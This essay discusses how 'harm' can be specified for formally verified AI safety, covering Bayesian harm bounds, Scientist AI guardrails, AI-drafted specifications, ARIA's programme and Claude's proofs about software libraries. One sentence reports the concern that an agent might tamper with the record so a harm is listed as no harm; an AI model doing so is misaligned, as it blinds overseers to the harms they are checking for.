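Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry argued in 2022 for specifying whole systems, even when nobody can specify their parts. No engineer can write a formula for which images contain a pedestrian, so the vision network in a self-driving car has no complete specification. But engineers can use positions and speeds to specify that the car must not collide with anything. If they can prove this for the whole car, taking its vision errors into account, they don't need to define what a pedestrian looks like.

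Many valuable properties are even simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. Proving any of these properties could prevent a great deal of harm, even though none of the specifications contains the word "harm".

However, somebody has to decide which narrow properties to prove, and a machine can satisfy all of them while doing damage that nobody listed. The DNA synthesizer might refuse every sequence on its list and still make a dangerous one that biologists discovered last week. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because whether its advice is harmful can depend on the user's health, job, family and plans, which no short list of properties covers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that general-purpose assistants may need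 broad definitions of harm. This reply therefore avoids the second premise only for machines with narrow jobs.

### Erring on the safe side

An author can accept that "harm" has no exact definition and look instead for a condition that is sufficient for safety. The exact boundary between harmful and harmless doesn't matter if the machine stays far away from it. For example, an author can require a robot arm to stop whenever anyone is within two metres, without defining which contacts are harmful. If an unforeseen case arises near the boundary, the arm has probably stopped already.

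It can be hard to tell whether a condition is sufficient. Suppose Hart's council cautiously bans everything with wheels from the park. The ban looks strict because it keeps out even prams and wheelchairs, but it lets in a hovercraft. The council could check for such gaps only by thinking of cases and deciding which ones are vehicles, the work it hoped to avoid. A rule cautious enough to cover every case, such as admitting nobody, would make the park useless.

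Caution also fails where both acting and waiting could cause harm, as when the ALMI robot finds its user on the floor. The author then has to compare the two harms, which requires a definition of harm.

### Learned predicates and a bound on harm

People recognise most harms without a definition, and a neural network can learn from their judgments. At level 4, a formula such as "harm → stop" keeps its logical structure, while a trained network determines whether "harm" holds. The network could capture distinctions that no author would think to write down. Developers can also retrain it when new cases appear, which suits a word with open texture.

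The network will sometimes be wrong, so it would help to know how wrong it could be. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for a system to compute a bound on the probability of harm before each action. The method doesn't require the developer to write a safety constraint. Harm is a yes-or-no variable H, and the system considers many *theories*, each assigning a probability to harm in a given situation.

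They explain the idea with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. An average of the members' predictions could be badly wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The highest prediction is safe, but one alarmist could then block everything. The compromise is to weight each theory by its *posterior*, its probability given the data so far, and pick the theory for which posterior × predicted harm is largest. In an invented example:

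| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 20% | 0.050 |
| C | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |

The average prediction is 10.2 per cent. Theory B has the largest product, so the system uses 20 per cent as its estimated bound. If A or B is true, the real probability of harm is no higher than that. If C is true, the real probability is 90 per cent and the bound fails. The true theory's product can't exceed the largest product, so the bound holds whenever the true theory is at least as probable as the chosen one. Bengio and colleagues prove that this eventually happens if the observations are independent draws from one fixed source and the true theory started with a nonzero probability. They also derive bounds for other kinds of data, but these hold only with a certain probability.

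The theorem handles uncertainty about facts much better than uncertainty about meaning. It assumes that no two theories predict exactly the same observations, because data could never distinguish theories that did. But two people can agree about everything that happens to a patient and still disagree about whether it harmed her. Data can distinguish their theories only if it includes someone's judgments about harm, and then the system learns to predict what those judges call harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of these judgments to future work. They also note that an agent might tamper with the record so that a harm is listed as no harm.

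In 2025 Bengio's group built the idea into a design called Scientist AI, which centres on a powerful predictor with no goals of its own. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, to interrupt an essential service and to create a new weakness. A separate layer compares these estimates with thresholds people set in advance, and allows or blocks the patch. Training doesn't reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions, so it should have no incentive to distort them.

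*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the mathematics. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, instead of abstaining, would raise the *log-odds* of harm by at least α. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose α is 0.5. The guardrail withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, because this adds 0.69 to the log-odds. It allows an answer that raises the probability from 50 to 60 per cent, because this adds only 0.41. A limit on the added probability could allow the first answer and withhold the second. An α below 0.4 would block both, but the guardrail would also withhold more answers overall. The choice of scale and threshold is another value judgement.

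The paper acknowledges that deciding which events count as harmful is "a normative decision" that people should make. They can express it in ordinary language, and the predictor keeps several interpretations open so that the guardrail can be cautious about all of them. That would save much formal writing. It also brings the method closer to level 2, because an AI system interprets the words, and an interpretation gets no weight if the people who wrote them don't think of it and the predictor doesn't generate it. Where abstaining is itself risky, the paper calls for a separate analysis of the threshold, so the problem of the fallen user remains.

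### AI drafts and human audits

At level 5, people read definitions instead of writing them. Most people find it easier to spot a bad definition of consent than to write a good one, and an AI system can offer ten drafts and show the cases where they differ. If the definitions are short, one careful reader could approve the work of many agents.

The best evidence comes from software. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the code and documentation of 29 open-source libraries and write rules for how other programs may use them. A typical rule is that a program may read a file only after opening it and before closing it. The agents extracted 234 such rules about the order of calls. The researchers checked the rules against the documentation by hand, and report that light inspection was enough and that they never had to rewrite a rule.

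They left out two libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and its specification would be too large to review properly. Both libraries encrypt internet connections, so they are the kind of software people would most like to verify. The cryptography company Succinct ran into a similar limit when it used Claude to formalize a research paper. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs and were the main human bottleneck. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, so the team spent most of its time revising them until a person could follow them, though better models may well write more readable ones.

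The volume of verified software is harder to fix. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. Reviewers used to assume that a proof that had taken years established something worth proving, and other experts had time to check, but a proof that took an afternoon doesn't provide that assurance.

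Both groups of auditors also had a text to check against, either documentation or a research paper, but a person auditing a definition of harm has only her own judgement and other people's. The audit is therefore a smaller version of the task of writing the definition, and a fluent draft may lead her to overlook what it leaves out.

### Shared libraries of atoms

If thousands of teams need the term "consent", they shouldn't each define it. One good definition, with a version number, test cases and a record of objections, could serve them all. Cryptographers already work this way. ArkLib, for example, is a shared library of formal definitions for a family of cryptographic proofs, and engineers can try to prove that production code matches them. Published standards also serve as shared definitions. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи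 AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, describes a proof by Claude that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to RFC 1950, a standard engineers had agreed on decades earlier, in 1996.

Suppose a definition takes 100 days to write, and each team then needs 3 days to check that it suits its own setting. If n teams share the definition, the work per team is 100/n + 3 days, which is 13 days for ten teams and 4 days for a hundred. Sharing among many teams nearly eliminates the writing time per team, but each team still spends 3 days checking.

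For "harm", that check includes the hardest questions. A definition that suits both surgery and a power grid would have to leave each team to fill in the baseline, the scale and the time of measurement. A definition that already specified these would be quicker to use but wrong for more of its users. RFC 1950 avoids this problem because all programs that exchange zlib files need the same format. A library could hold several definitions of a word like "informed", whose legal meaning varies between countries, and still save each hospital from writing its own from scratch.

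### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards narrow properties. It originally planned to pay a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use its mathematical tools, but it cancelled that strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had also already concluded that ARIA would probably not select any team.

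Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now often communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires, and AI is making sophisticated attacks there available to more people. He also wanted results sooner, and information technology gives faster feedback than physical infrastructure. The programme was first planned in the hope of an international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann, who now directs it, says the programme also changed direction because such an agreement looks less likely to come in time. It now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

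These reasons concern the pace of AI, the threat of attacks and the prospects for agreement, so they are no evidence that ARIA found "harm" too difficult to define. But because of the change, its first applications will provide little evidence about whether anyone can define it.

A firewall specification still needs basic terms, such as "authorised" in "the firewall passes only authorised traffic". The operator of a water system can define "authorised" by listing machines and keys, which is much easier than defining harm. But if the list still includes the key of a contractor who left last year, the firewall will let him in, even though the proof that it follows the list is correct.

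### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The largest recent test of proofs that take little human labor also concerns software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. For comparison, verifying the seL4 microkernel took about twenty person-years.

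Nobody wrote new specifications for most of this work. Many libraries already have *fuzz harnesses*, small test programs that feed a library random bytes to see whether it crashes. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the process went like this:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Software automatically generates the theorem that this program never crashes on any input below 64 megabytes.
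3. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some of these bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and random testing would be unlikely to reach them.

"Crash" is close to an ideal atom. The extra checks determine what counts as a crash, so the definition and the detector are almost the same. People with very different values would agree on whether a program had read memory it shouldn't. With an atom like this, guarantees become easier to obtain as proofs become easier to produce, and the first reply to the inescapability argument succeeds.

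Even so, the authoring problem came back in the harness. Lim and colleagues illustrate it with a small invented library that reads data in chunks. Suppose a program opens a stream of 64 bytes, reads 40, and asks for another 40. Only 24 are left, but the library compares the request with the total of 64, so it copies 40 bytes, 16 of which lie beyond the end of the data and might contain a password. The library's harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The theorem that this harness never crashes is true for every input, but it doesn't cover programs that read twice, which can still trigger the bug.

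The real harnesses are often just as narrow. In the 29 libraries that Lim and colleagues studied, the fuzz harnesses used 22.1 per cent of the available functions on average. For cJSON, which reads and writes a common data format, they used 6.5 per cent. The agents' new specifications allow any legal sequence of calls and cover 89.3 per cent of the functions on average. The researchers also found new bugs by using these specifications for ordinary testing. Lim and colleagues have published the corresponding theorems as a challenge. Nobody has proved them yet, and they are harder because the library's state can change over an unlimited number of calls.

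The missing atom was "legal use of the library". It has hardly any moral content, but somebody still had to find it in scattered documentation, write it down and check it. The authoring bottleneck therefore comes from scope as well as value judgements, because a guarantee about everything a library's users may do requires a description of all those uses. AI seems able to do much of this descriptive work, at least where documentation exists.

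The proofs also leave most of a program's purpose unchecked. Some harnesses check more than crashes, such as whether compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. But a messaging app could send every message to the wrong person without crashing. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they proved instead of saying that software is "formally verified". He expects the method to work best for parts such as databases, which have clean mathematical definitions, and worst for those closest to the user, where correctness depends on taste and demand.

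Programmers call the messaging fault a *logic bug*, a conflict between what software does and the often unwritten rules for how it should behave. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. A model can evidently infer some of the unwritten rules well enough to notice a violation. But before anyone can prove that a program has no such bugs, somebody must write the rules down and confirm that they are the ones its users want.
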